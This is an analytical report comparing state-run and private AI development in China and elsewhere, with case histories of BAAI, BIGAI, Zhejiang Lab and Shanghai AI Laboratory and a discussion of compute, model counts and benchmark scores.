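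The European Union is planning a more ambitious public programme. According to interface, a European think tank, the EU wants five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each, and a €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital cost. Each would have about an eighth of the Indiana site's present capacity. Pilz and colleagues would have classed them as mixed because the public contribution exceeds a quarter.

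But a government can train a model without owning the computers. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of theirs from cloud companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the leading developers together probably used less than half. A state with enough money could rent from the same suppliers if American export rules allowed it. Private developers can also use public machines. Pilz and colleagues think the French company Mistral probably trained Mistral Large on Leonardo, a publicly owned supercomputer in Italy.

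### Model filings in China

The Chinese government has required developers to file public-facing generative AI models with regulators since 2023, so researchers can count developers there directly. *China's AI Landscape*, Qian's article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, analyses more than 6,000 records up to November 2025. Some describe models that an organisation trained or adapted, others services that run on somebody else's model, and others particular algorithms for producing text, images, video or sound.

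Private companies dominated model development and deployment throughout the period. State bodies became more active but remained secondary. Among state-owned companies, China Telecom had five models, China Mobile three and the IT group Inspur seven. Many of the 6,000 records are not for separate models, so dividing these fifteen models by 6,000 would not give a meaningful market share.

The counts are also a poor measure of who does the most work, because a filing covers a family of models and developers rarely file again for a new version. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 were very different models but share a single "DeepSeek" entry. Inspur has seven entries, so a simple count makes it look several times as active as DeepSeek. Counting each version would probably widen the private companies' lead, since the most prolific of them released new models every few months in 2025.

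The registry may also miss some state activity because the rules apply only to services for the public. It excludes military systems and models that an organisation uses only internally, such as one a state-owned company trained for its own engineers. Approval of a new model usually takes two to five months, so the registry lags slightly behind what exists.

Dozens of cities also pay developers a one-time reward of 500,000 to 5 million yuan for each filing. Shanghai's Xuhui District raised its reward from 2 million to 5 million yuan, about $715,000, between 2023 and 2025. The higher reward exceeds the roughly $535,000 that the start-up MiniMax reported spending on rented computers to train its M1 model. Hangzhou offers 50 million yuan for a foundation model trained on at least 10 billion tokens, less than a thousandth of the text that DeepSeek used for V3.

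With rewards like these, some companies presumably file models they would not otherwise have built, or choose the city that pays best. Five provinces account for more than 80 per cent of the activity, and Qian warns against treating their totals as a measure of innovation. The subsidies also make it harder to separate public from private, since a privately owned Chinese start-up may receive money from the district government and vouchers for computing time from the city. Much of what Chinese local governments spend on AI therefore goes to private developers, whose success is partly a result of state support, though not of state management.

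The registry is more informative about what state bodies build. Shanghai AI Laboratory and a few universities have filed general-purpose models, but most public institutions have chosen narrow subjects. Tongji University has a model for civil engineering, and a government information centre in Guangxi has one for the laws of China and South-East Asian countries. Public hospitals run five medical assistants, and state-controlled banks run seven customer-service assistants. Qian thinks state bodies are filling gaps that private companies ignore. If she is right, many of them were never competing with DeepSeek, and their absence from the top of a capability ranking doesn't show that they failed.

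### Notable models by sector

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the latest annual survey from Stanford University's AI institute, counts only models on Epoch AI's list of notable models, which are those that advanced the state of the art, have historical significance or attracted many citations. Of the 95 notable models from 2025, 87 came from industry, five from collaborations between companies and universities, one from a university alone and two from other organisations. OpenAI had 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

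The trend began before ChatGPT was released. Pilz and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that the academic share of large-scale models fell from about 65 per cent in 2012 to 10 per cent in 2023.

Stanford HAI has no separate category for government. A model from a state-owned company would normally count as industry, and one from a state-run laboratory could fall under academia or "other", which also covers non-profits. None of the state-run laboratories from China, Britain or the Emirates is among the twenty organisations in its chart for 2025. Tsinghua University, which belongs to the Chinese state, appears with four models. Most of these must have been joint work, since only one model in the whole list came from academia alone.

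Epoch AI's staff choose the models by hand, and Stanford HAI cautions that the list is not a census. The criteria favour laboratories that are already ahead. A laboratory that matches the best model six months late has not advanced the state of the art, so its model would need many citations or some historical importance to get on the list. A laboratory that narrowly missed the frontier can therefore have the same count as one that never tried. Frequent releases also raise the count. OpenAI could hardly have reached 19 in a year unless successive versions counted separately, whereas the Chinese registry would probably have recorded them as one or two families.

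Ranking models by training compute avoids having to judge their importance. Pilz and colleagues list the 25 largest known training runs as of March 2025. Private companies carried out 24 of them, and Saudi Arabia's state oil company carried out the other, Aramco Metabrain AI. In their list of the largest Chinese runs, TeleChat2-115B, from state-owned China Telecom, ranks fifth, ahead of DeepSeek-V3. Some state-owned companies have evidently been able to pay for very large training runs, but no government laboratory or university appears on the worldwide list.

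### Resources and ownership

Public bodies produced few of the notable models, but they also own little of the computing power. Their share of it in 2025 was between 1 and 9 per cent, leaving aside the missing Chinese machines and the mixed projects. Universities produced 1 per cent of the notable models on their own, or 6 per cent if joint projects with companies count in full. These ranges overlap, so public bodies may have produced about as many notable models as expected from their share of computing power, and the counts alone don't show that governments are bad at building AI. The comparison is rough, since much of that computing power went to physics and climate simulations, and some university researchers rented or borrowed chips from companies.

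Frontier's history suggests that more computing power would not necessarily have been enough. The counts cannot separate the effect of state ownership from the effects of budget, staff and mission, because public bodies differed from frontier developers in all of these. A well-designed public laboratory might do much better than the average university or ministry. Testing that with a count would require a fair number of government laboratories with tens of thousands of modern chips and orders to build a frontier model, and there have been very few.

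## Case histories from Beijing: BAAI and BIGAI

In June 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT came out, the government-run Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) announced WuDao 2.0, then the largest AI model in the world by number of parameters and ten times the size of OpenAI's GPT-3. BAAI never turned it into a widely used product, and people from its projects founded private companies that now make some of China's best models. A second laboratory, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), has argued throughout this period that large language models are a mistake. The same city government and the same two universities back both laboratories, so they differ mainly in research strategy.

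### Part-time professors

Beijing's science commission and the university district of Haidian launched BAAI with help from the Ministry of Science and Technology. Its other supporters included Peking University, Tsinghua University, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the companies Baidu, Xiaomi and Megvii, according to *Dispatch from the Beijing Academy of AI Conference (BAAI) 2019* (2019), an issue of Jeffrey Ding's ChinAI newsletter on Chinese AI.

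BAAI paid many of its senior researchers to work part-time while they kept their posts at universities and companies. At the stipend Xinhua reported, paying all 300 planned scholars at once would have cost 150 million yuan, or about $21 million, a year. BAAI apparently stopped well short of that. In November 2021, Beijing Daily counted more than 160 full-time researchers and engineers and 94 part-time scholars, whose stipends would have come to about 47 million yuan a year. BAAI's total budget is unclear, since it also had to pay the full-time staff and find computing time.

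Its size is uncertain too. Wikipedia's *Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence* puts the staff at about 100 in 2023, compared with an earlier figure of 260. The difference may reflect who was counted rather than a fall in staff, since *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021) reported about 100 researchers in June 2021.

By paying stipends, BAAI could recruit well-known professors without matching company salaries or asking them to give up permanent jobs. But the scholars' students, inventions and main loyalties stayed elsewhere, so it was hard to tell what BAAI itself had added. Ding gave an example in 2019. BAAI's director had boasted of releasing the world's largest dataset for training software to recognise objects in pictures. The paper that introduced the dataset came from Megvii, whose chief scientist supervised the work, and it listed BAAI as one of three public funders.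 BAAI had also set up joint laboratories with Megvii and the retailer JD.com, and Ding wondered why the companies did not just work with a university. His "cynical take" was that BAAI existed partly to persuade bureaucrats that they were doing exciting things in AI.

He wrote this when BAAI was a year old. His doubt also applies to Beijing Daily's figure of more than 1,470 papers in three years, because BAAI had only "assisted" in publishing them. It applies less well to WuDao, which needed more engineers and computing power than a professor's own group usually had.

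### WuDao 2.0

BAAI released the first WuDao in March 2021 and the second in June. BAAI's chairman, Zhang Hongjiang, called the project "a power plant for the future of AI". According to Du, the team moved fast because some of its core members had worked on China's national supercomputers and could get time on them. This is a clear case of state connections helping a laboratory build a model.

WuDao 2.0 was a mixture-of-experts model, which is awkward to train because the experts are spread across many machines. For every token, a small scoring function picks the experts to use, and the training software has to send the token's data to the right machines and bring the results back. Google's system for this needed Google's own chips and software. BAAI's researchers wrote FastMoE, which did this in PyTorch, a standard open-source framework, and ran on ordinary GPUs as well as supercomputers.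 They published FastMoE for anyone to use, and it may have been more useful than the model.

The number of parameters was a poor guide to the model's ability, partly because BAAI had too little text for a model of that size. The South China Morning Post's *Beijing-funded AI researchers surpass Google* gives the training data as 4.9 terabytes of images and text, including 1.2 terabytes each of Chinese and English text. At roughly four bytes a token, the text comes to

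2.4 × 10¹² bytes ÷ 4 ≈ 6 × 10¹¹ tokens,

or about one token for every three of the 1.75 trillion parameters. In 2022, Google's DeepMind trained a model called Chinchilla on 20 tokens for every parameter, and it beat models several times its size. At Chinchilla's ratio, WuDao's text would have suited a model with about 30 billion parameters.

That ratio comes from models that use every parameter on every token, so it does not apply directly to a mixture-of-experts model. If WuDao used only a sixtieth of its parameters for each token, it had enough training text. But it would then have done only about as much computation per token as an ordinary 30-billion-parameter model, so its headline parameter count still meant little.

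BAAI's evidence that WuDao was good came mostly from smaller models in the same family. It reported that one, CogView, drew pictures from written descriptions better than OpenAI's DALL-E, and that others beat OpenAI's CLIP and Google's ALIGN at matching pictures with captions. These were respectable results for 2021, if BAAI's own tests were fair, but they did not show that the giant model wrote or reasoned better than GPT-3. Tsinghua University links the 1.75 trillion parameters to the language model Wen Hui, but the achievement it mentions is writing poetry at a near-human level.

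BAAI kept building larger models for a while and released BaGuaLu, with 14.5 trillion parameters. *Trends in China's LLMs*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the race for ever larger models slowed after Chinchilla showed how much the amount of training data mattered. By January 2026, BAAI's president, Wang Zhongyuan, was saying that "the competition is no longer about how large the parameters are", according to TMTPost's *China's BAAI Sees AI Shifting From Language Models to Physical World Understanding*.

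BAAI had commercial plans. Du reported that it planned to gather its models in 2022 into a platform that outside software could use, much as OpenAI had done with GPT-3, and that Alibaba wanted to design clothes with CogView. Huang Tiejun, then BAAI's director, expected industry to pay only for the few biggest and best models. He was roughly right, but private companies ended up selling those models.

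Wang explained the difference in an interview with 贝壳财经, the Beijing News's financial service (*AI浪潮录｜王仲远：功成不必在我，智源的朋友遍天下*, 2026). BAAI began much like OpenAI, as a non-profit whose director answered to a board. OpenAI later became a commercial company, while BAAI stayed a non-profit and helped its researchers start companies. BAAI therefore lacked the revenue and private investment that OpenAI used to pay for each larger model.

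### The founders and their companies

Zhipu is the most important of these companies. Its founder, Tang Jie, was BAAI's deputy head for academic affairs and presented WuDao's test results at the 2021 launch. Zhipu came out of Tsinghua's computer-science department in 2019, two years before WuDao, according to WireScreen's *Built and Owned* (2026). In 2021, Tang therefore had ties to a university, a state-run laboratory and a start-up at the same time, which BAAI's part-time system made easy.

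The technology also overlapped. GovAI gives GLM as another name for the Wen Hui model in the first WuDao, and Zhipu still calls its models GLM. The GLM series, which has roots in a state-run laboratory, has come close to the frontier with GLM-5.2, although a private company did most of the work.

Yang Zhilin, who also took part in BAAI's projects, founded Moonshot AI in April 2023 and is its chief executive. Caixin Global's *The Emergence of the Six Little Tigers* (2025) reports 36 million monthly users for Moonshot's chatbot, Kimi. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor, co-founded ModelBest in 2022 and is its chief scientist. Wang He, from Peking University, founded the robot maker Galbot in 2023. Liu, like Tang, kept his university connection after starting a company.

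WireScreen names five independent companies as leading developers of Chinese frontier models, and the founders of two of them, Zhipu and Moonshot, had worked on BAAI projects. If BAAI deserves the credit, this is a good record for a laboratory of a few hundred people at most. Tsinghua has at least as strong a claim to credit for Zhipu, and still owns 3.5 per cent of it. BAAI probably contributed large computers and a big engineering team when few people in China were training language models. Tang and Yang might well have started their companies without it, though perhaps later or with less experience.

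### Lost talent or intended result

The obvious criticism is that the state paid for the early research and then lost the researchers. When the interviewer from 贝壳财经 asked Wang whether he regretted this, he quoted a Chinese saying that means "success need not be mine". He said BAAI's job is to do research that universities cannot do and companies do not want to do, and to hand projects over once they are ready for the market. The new companies bring BAAI research money and become its partners. 贝壳财经's earlier video report *为什么智源是中国AI的黄埔军校？* (2026) compared BAAI to Whampoa, the military academy that trained many of China's leading officers in the 1920s.

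City policy supports Wang's account. Beijing now has ten new-type research institutions, and the first, a biology institute from 2003, has produced ten drug companies, including BeiGene, worth more than 300 billion yuan. 北京日报's *10家新型研发机构推动成果产出 “试验田”孵化千亿市值药企* (2026) quotes a city official who wants the institutions to turn more of their research into industry. By that standard, BAAI has succeeded.

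BAAI's leaders have been less consistent. In 2021 they planned a commercial platform and wanted BAAI to be one of the world's top three AI research institutions by 2028, the end of its first decade. In May 2025 Huang still put research first, calling the incubation of companies a by-product and saying the real aim was to become a world-class institution (Peking University Brain-inspired Lab, *Huang Tiejun*, 2025). Wang admits that BAAI faces "resource constraints" and says the most important thing he has learned there is to let go of the idea that talented people must stay. That sounds partly like a policy and partly like making the best of a situation he could not change. The city probably wanted companies, but BAAI seems to have wanted to keep more of the work for itself than its resources allowed.

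The public has kept a small share of the gains. WireScreen found that government bodies own 4.9 per cent of Zhipu and, through layers of investment funds, 18.1 per cent of Moonshot's main Chinese company. Yang holds 51.8 per cent. Moonshot's five largest government shareholders include the national pension fund and Shenzhen's finance bureau, but not the city of Beijing, which helped fund BAAI.

Whether this counts as success depends on what the government wanted. A city that wants an AI industry can be pleased with BAAI. Schneier and Sanders want the public to own and direct the models, and by that standard a laboratory whose best work ends up in companies has failed, however capable its researchers were. Private laboratories lose people in the same way. WireScreen looked at the careers of 52 leaders of Chinese AI and found that 16 had worked at Microsoft, most of them at its research laboratory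 in Beijing.

### BAAI since 2024

Wang left a vice-president's job at a large internet company to run BAAI in 2024. The laboratory has since shifted from competing with its former researchers on chatbots to working on multimodal models, which handle pictures and video as well as text, and on embodied AI, which controls robots.

BAAI's main multimodal series is Emu. It converts text, pictures and video into tokens and learns to predict the next token in the mixed sequence, so a single method covers both understanding pictures and making them. *Nature* published the paper on Emu3 in January 2026. The technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), in *2026北京智源大会开幕* (2026), describes it as the first large-model work led by a Chinese research institution to appear there, though DeepSeek, a company, had published in *Nature* a few months earlier. For robots, BAAI has RoboBrain and an early version of Physis,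 a "world model" meant to predict the next physical state of its surroundings, such as where coffee goes when someone knocks over a cup.

BAAI calls Physis the first general model of its kind, but Huang, now its chairman, says world models are still at an early stage, according to 智东西's *70分钟深度对话黄铁军* (2026). Private companies could compete here too. The interviewer from 贝壳财经 suggested to Wang that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra might replace specialised robot models. He answered that a factory cannot stop its production line whenever the connection to a distant data centre fails, and that a robot's mistakes can do permanent harm. Those are reasons to run models locally and test them carefully, but they don't show that BAAI will build the best ones.

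The laboratory also does work that looks more like a public service. FlagOS, which BAAI develops with an open-source community, is software that sits between AI models and chips. Engineers can connect each model and each chip to this common layer once instead of adapting every model to every type of chip, so 10 models and 32 chips need 42 adaptations rather than 320. Leiphone reports that FlagOS supports 32 chips from 18 manufacturers. China has many small chip makers trying to replace Nvidia, and none of them has much reason to write software for the others, so it makes sense for a state-backed laboratory to do it. FlagOS had about 375,000 downloads by June 2026.

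BAAI's models had more than a billion downloads by then, up from 47 million two years earlier. Jiang (2024) reported the earlier figure in *Beijing non-profit academy offers open-source AI tools to fuel country's adoption* and compared it with 1.2 million for Meta's Llama 3. The comparison favoured BAAI because Llama 3 had been out for only two months and BAAI's figure covered all its models. Many of the downloads are probably of BGE, a series of embedding models. These turn passages of text into lists of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings, so that a search program can find related passages. Small models like these tend to be downloaded more often, so a billion downloads shows that BAAI's models are widely used in the background of other people's software, but it is weak evidence of how BAAI would compare with a frontier developer.

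Some of BAAI's newest work is medical. The institute and Anzhen Hospital in Beijing built a system that reads MRI scans of the heart. Wang says it diagnoses as accurately as the hospital's best specialists (郑, 2026, *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期*), but this is the developer's own judgement.

Many people in Chinese AI know BAAI best for its annual conference, which drew more than 10,000 registrations in June 2026. 每日经济新闻's *“AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026) traces how the main attractions changed. In 2023 they were foreign guests, Sam Altman of OpenAI and the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. In 2024 they were the founders of Chinese start-ups, and staff had to help Yang Zhilin get through a crowd of admirers. BAAI can still bring everyone together, but the audience that year came to see Yang, who had worked on its projects and now ran his own company.

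### BIGAI and the case against language models

Zhu Songchun, a computer-vision researcher who had spent years at the University of California, Los Angeles, became BIGAI's founding director in late 2020. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) lists the institute's backers as the city government and the national ministries of science and education, and its partners as Peking and Tsinghua universities. BIGAI's stated purpose from the start was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks. Zhu told state bodies that the project was as important as "two bombs, one satellite", the programme that gave China nuclear weapons and its first satellite.

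*Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes BIGAI as having about 30 leading scientists who had studied at American and British universities, and premises for a staff of 1,000. The premises show how large the sponsors wanted BIGAI to become, but the institute may never have filled them.

Zhu calls his approach "small data, big task", whereas language models are trained on one simple task with an enormous amount of text. He wants a system that learns many tasks from little data, as a child does, and has its own goals. BIGAI's design for such a system is called CUV, for cognition, utility and value. Caixin Global's *China's Strategy to Win the AI Race* (2026), a favourable commentary, says that CUV gives a machine motives that let it act independently. According to CSET, Zhu thought large language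 models were the wrong method and too expensive to be feasible.

The forecast about expense has held up badly, since several Chinese start-ups and at least one state-owned telephone company have trained them. Zhu has not changed his mind. In a July 2026 speech, reproduced in 网易's *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026), he argued that intelligence comes from within and cannot be a passive fitting of data. He also said that AI had not yet reached industry on a large scale, and that a sharp fall in technology shares had confirmed his doubts about big data, big computing power and big models.

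Share prices are weak evidence on this point, because investors can overpay for a technology that works. Zhu himself likened the boom to the internet bubble of 1999, which he said left behind cables and skilled people that supported twenty years of American dominance. Wang, at the other Beijing laboratory, says language models already show the abilities of AGI in programming, mathematics and science, though he agrees with Zhu that they are far from mastering the physical world.

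BIGAI's results are hard to compare with anyone else's. In January 2024 it showed Tong Tong, a simulated small child that sets itself tasks in a virtual home. It has also proposed the Tong Test, which rates a system on vision, language, cognition, movement and learning, and on values ranging from bodily needs to social ones. According to Wikipedia's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence*, researchers elsewhere have not widely adopted the test. Because BIGAI rejects the usual approach to AI, it has some reason to reject the usual benchmarks too, but this leaves outsiders with little except its own description by which to judge its progress. After six years, nothing from BIGAI has had an effect on the field comparable to that of Zhipu's or Moonshot's models.

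An institute built around one scientist's theory cannot easily give it up. BIGAI's mission includes the theory of its director, Zhu. BAAI had no such doctrine, so it could change course more easily, and it stopped competing on parameter count once that no longer brought results. A start-up with Zhu's views would have needed to persuade new investors every year or two, and would probably have changed its approach or closed by now.

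This kind of patience is also one of the better arguments for public research. Canadian public money helped Hinton continue working on neural networks when most computer scientists thought they were a dead end, and six years would have been too soon to judge his work. In 2020, when GPT-3 was new, it was reasonable for a government to fund an alternative in case language models stalled.

Beijing funded both large models and alternatives to them. Johnson describes city measures from 2023 that supported research on large models, shared computing power and open training data, as well as "new paths toward AGI" through robots and brain-inspired systems. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025) finds the same mixture nationally, with large models still receiving a significant part of the investment while leading state-funded institutes explore other approaches. If the city had relied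 on Zhu's judgement alone, its laboratories would have missed the most important development in AI of the past six years. China would probably still have had DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund and did not depend on officials choosing the right theory.

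## Case histories from Hangzhou and Shanghai: Zhejiang Lab and Shanghai AI Laboratory

The government of Zhejiang province and Zhejiang University founded Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou in September 2017. The laboratory was already large when DeepSeek started in the same city in 2023, but it has never published a model that competes with DeepSeek's. Shanghai AI Laboratory, under 200 kilometres away, has probably come closer to doing so than any other Chinese government laboratory, largely by starting from models that private companies had published.

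### Radio bursts, rice and very small forces

Yicai Global reported 2,200 employees at Zhejiang Lab in July 2023, and more than 90 per cent of the research staff had doctorates. The lab's funding is less clear. Zhu Shiqiang, the first director, said at the opening that no laboratory in the province was larger or had more investment. If each employee cost 400,000 yuan a year, which is a guess, the 2023 payroll would have been about 880 million yuan ($120 million), before any spending on computers or instruments.

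The early projects had little in common. In September 2022 the laboratory presented more than ten results at once, and 浙江日报 (2022), the provincial newspaper, described several of them. One was Yaoguang, an operating system that joins different kinds of computers into a single pool. Researchers used it for astronomy, drug discovery, crop breeding, materials and genetics. It helped a team find the first known continuously active source of fast radio bursts in data from FAST, China's giant radio telescope, and *Nature* published the discovery. Two agricultural institutes were trying out the software for breeding.

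Other groups built hardware. One instrument could detect a force of 4.2 × 10⁻²³ newtons, far less than the gravitational pull between two people on opposite sides of the Earth. The engineers buried its base 17 metres down to keep out vibration. Another machine carves chip patterns with ten laser beams at a time. The laboratory hoped it would reduce China's dependence on foreign equipment.

Some of this was serious science, but less than three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, none of the projects in the newspaper's account was a large language model.

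### The computing satellites

In July 2023 the province appointed Wang Jian as director. He had been an executive at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing before he founded Alibaba's cloud-computing business in 2009 and managed the development of its operating system. GEO, an intergovernmental group on earth observation, still listed him as director in May 2026.

The laboratory's most prominent project under Wang, the Three-Body Computing Constellation, resembles a cloud business, with a network of satellites that carry AI models and process data in space. The laboratory works on the computing technology and coordinates the project, while companies, universities and other institutes supply satellites, chips and many of the models. The laboratory neither builds nor owns the satellites, according to 浙江在线's *把AI送入近地轨道，让算力在星辰间流转* (2026). The first launch came nine months after the project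 was approved.

Li Chao, the chief engineer, explains the purpose of onboard computing in the Hangzhou government's *Space-AI computing solutions paving way for faster smart tech development* (2026). One remote-sensing satellite can produce about 100 terabytes of data a day, but ground stations and bandwidth are so limited that people can effectively use less than a tenth of it. A computer on board can select the useful data and send only that.

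Two of the satellites look for gamma-ray bursts, brief flashes of radiation from distant explosions. The laboratory says its model cuts their daily transmissions from several hundred megabytes to a few tens of kilobytes, a roughly 10,000-fold reduction, and identifies bursts with 99 per cent accuracy. In November 2025 the constellation detected a fire in north-western China during routine photography and marked out the flames and smoke. China Youth Daily's *三体计算星座* (2026) reports that three satellites together mapped water, some of it under ice, in February 2026. These accounts all come from the laboratory, and a single successful trial doesn't show how often the system misses a fire or reports one that isn't there.

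A rocket put the first 12 satellites into orbit in May 2025. Two more followed on 24 July 2026, one a weather satellite and the other a test of a Chinese-made GPU (*双星发射！三体计算星座加速组网*, from 浙江在线 (2026)). That makes 14, although newspace.im's *Space Data Center Constellations* (2026) still listed 12 a week later. It also lists them under ADA Space, the laboratory's main commercial partner, which has its own plan for 2,800 satellites. ADA Space finished building five more in November 2026 and was waiting to launch them, according to IT之家's *国星宇航“星算”计划 03 组卫星下线、近期择机发射，目标 2800 颗算力卫星组网* (2026). As with BAAI's papers, it is difficult to tell how much of the result to credit to the state laboratory.

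The satellites' computing power is small by the standards of AI development. The first 12 can perform a combined 5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. One Nvidia H100 has a peak of about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual for training, and twice that at lower precision, so the 12 satellites match between two and a half and five H100s, fewer than the eight in an ordinary AI server. China Daily (2025) gives the target for the finished constellation as 10¹⁸ operations a second, equivalent to 500 to 1,000 H100s, or at most half a per cent of the capacity of xAI's Colossus computer in March 2025.

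The satellites are for running models, though, and a small model may be enough to spot smoke. According to the Hangzhou government's *China demonstrates AI computing power in outer space with satellite network breakthrough* (2026), the constellation had 10 AI models in orbit in February 2026. It had 20 by July. The largest has 8 billion parameters.

Wang's schedule has slipped badly. According to GMT8 Press' *Wang Jian* (2025), he said in May 2025 that the laboratory would have more than 50 satellites in place that year, but only 12 were launched. The plan is now for about 100 by 2027 and 1,000 by 2032. Going from 14 to 100 by the end of 2027 would mean adding about five satellites a month from August 2026. Private companies are even further behind their own plans. By newspace.im's count, the American start-up Starcloud had launched one of a planned 88,000 satellites, and most of the others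 had launched none. On this evidence, a state laboratory helped to set up the largest project of its kind, but it is still unclear whether anyone needs such a project.

Wang told reporters there was no hurry to say what the constellation is for, since nobody imagined washing machines when electricity was new. A sponsor who accepts this argument cannot tell a slow success from a failure, though Wang may be right about infrastructure in general.

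### Models for earth scientists

GeoGPT is the laboratory's set of language models for geologists and other earth scientists. Its developers further trained open-weight models of about 70 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, on geoscience texts and questions. This is a sensible way to make a specialist model on a modest budget, but GeoGPT's general ability still comes mostly from Meta's and Alibaba's work.

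The laboratory is also developing a foundation model for science as a whole. Shi Junhui, deputy head of its centre for earth and space science computing, told China Youth Daily that leading language models are still far from reliable on specialised scientific problems. They are trained on people's written descriptions of science rather than on the measurements themselves. He wants developers to include scientific data directly in the training. Shanghai AI Laboratory has done this on a much larger scale and published the results.

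### In the same city as DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek began in Hangzhou in the same month that Wang took over Zhejiang Lab. Seventeen months later, it had a staff of about 200, less than a tenth of the laboratory's, and released V3. Alibaba's Qwen models also come from Hangzhou. At the end of May 2026, Qwen3.7 Max scored 57 on the Intelligence Index and the leading model scored 61, according to lmlearning.cn's copy of the ranking, *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026).

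Zhejiang Lab's location does not explain its absence from the rankings. Hangzhou had the engineers and was evidently a good enough place to build strong language models.

State ownership does not obviously explain the gap between Zhejiang Lab and Hangzhou's private companies. The laboratory worked on telescopes, rice and satellites, and there is little sign that it ever tried to build a general model at the frontier. The companies also had resources of their own. DeepSeek's parent, a hedge fund, had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips before US export controls began, and Alibaba owned one of the largest clouds in Asia. DeepSeek and Qwen are also the best-known successes among the city's many AI companies, so comparing the laboratory only with them overstates how well private companies did.

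Zhejiang Lab describes itself as a non-profit that does not compete with companies for profit. If that is true, it stayed out of language models partly by choice. Alibaba was already training Qwen in the same city, so a second model might have wasted public money. The comparison suggests that a province can give a laboratory more than 2,000 people and a famous technologist as director and still not get a frontier language model if it sets the laboratory other goals.

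### From InternLM to Intern-S1-Pro

Shanghai AI Laboratory has worked on large models more persistently than Zhejiang Lab. The city set it up in 2020 under Tang Xiao'ou, the founder of the computer-vision company SenseTime. Zhou Bowen, who had led AI research at the retailer JD.com, became director after Tang died in December 2023.

The laboratory's first large language model, InternLM, came out in June 2023. It was a joint project with SenseTime and several universities. By the developers' own figures it had 104 billion parameters and 1.6 trillion training tokens, which gives

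C ≈ 6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (1.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 1.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The first InternLM was a large training run for China at the time, but the later models were much smaller. InternLM2, from early 2024, had at most 20 billion parameters. InternLM3, from January 2025, had 8 billion and was trained on 4 trillion tokens, which took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, a fifth as much as the first InternLM. DeepSeek had just used 17 times as much compute as InternLM3 to train V3. The laboratory promoted InternLM3 as cheap to train, and small models are useful to researchers with few chips. But the laboratory's published training runs were shrinking while private developers were increasing theirs.

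The laboratory returned to large models in July 2025 with Intern-S1, this time starting from Qwen3-235B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model from Alibaba. It added one component for reading images and another for series of measurements, then trained the whole model on 5 trillion more tokens. More than half of these were scientific, according to Bai, Cai and colleagues (2025) in *Intern-S1*.

Intern-S1-Pro followed on 4 February 2026. The laboratory describes it as the largest open scientific model in the world, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026). It has a trillion parameters and uses 22 billion of them for each token. Zou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Intern-S1-Pro* how they enlarged Intern-S1 without starting again. They copied its experts to make four times as many, 512 in all, and sorted them into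 eight groups. For each token the model picks one expert from every group. Each group runs on its own share of the chips, so all the chips get the same amount of work and none runs out of memory because its experts are chosen too often.

The copies start out nearly identical and drift apart as training continues. The enlarged model's performance depended on which experts the engineers put in each group. In a trial on a smaller model, they gave every group copies of the experts that the old model had ranked first or second, and the enlarged model did slightly better than the original. When they spread the old model's first eight choices across the groups, the score fell by more than 20 points. They suspect that the top-ranked experts are the best trained, so every group needs some.

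The laboratory then trained the enlarged model on 6 trillion more tokens, including about 270 billion tokens of descriptions of scientific images. It produced these descriptions by cutting figures out of papers and having other models describe them.

Most of the computation behind Intern-S1-Pro was Alibaba's. The language model used about 22 billion parameters per token at every stage, so the training compute at each stage is roughly proportional to the number of tokens. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, and the laboratory added 5 trillion for Intern-S1 and 6 trillion for the Pro version. Alibaba's share is therefore

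36 ÷ (36 + 5 + 6) ≈ 77 per cent.

This leaves out reinforcement learning, for which neither developer gives a comparable figure. Training the Pro version on the laboratory's own 6 trillion tokens took about 7.9 × 10²³ FLOP, slightly less than the original InternLM. Zou and colleagues credit more than 170 people, so the team was large, but the project did not need a frontier developer's budget.

### Scores in science and in general tasks

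Zou and colleagues compared Intern-S1-Pro with two closed American models and two Chinese open-weight ones. Kimi K2.5, from the private company Moonshot, is the closest match because it also has a trillion parameters. All the scores in this table come from Shanghai AI Laboratory.

| Test | Intern-S1-Pro | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciReasoner (mixed science) | 55.5 | 15.3 | 13.6 | 14.7 |
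| Biology-Instruction (DNA, RNA and proteins) | 52.5 | 10.7 | 10.2 | 12.0 |
| MatBench (properties of materials) | 72.8 | 60.0 | 53.6 | 64.9 |
| MicroVQA (microscope images) | 63.3 | 55.4 | 60.4 | 69.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 86.6 | 87.1 | 85.9 | 89.3 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 93.1 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 95.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 74.3 | 85.0 | 87.7 | 86.9 |

On the full list, Intern-S1-Pro came first on six of the nine science tests and on two of the twelve general ones, which involved locating objects in pictures and drawing icons. It trailed Kimi in mathematics and, by more than ten points, in programming. It was a good open model in general ability but did not match the best private one of its size.

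The huge margins in biology and mixed science should be read with caution. Several of the science tests come from collections that also contain training questions. Zou and colleagues say they trained on the biology collection, which OpenAI and Google probably did not. A model trained on similar questions can outscore a more capable one that has never seen the format. Researchers at the laboratory also created SciReasoner, the test with the most striking result. On tests that require an expert reading of an image, such as MicroVQA, the differences were small and Gemini was ahead.

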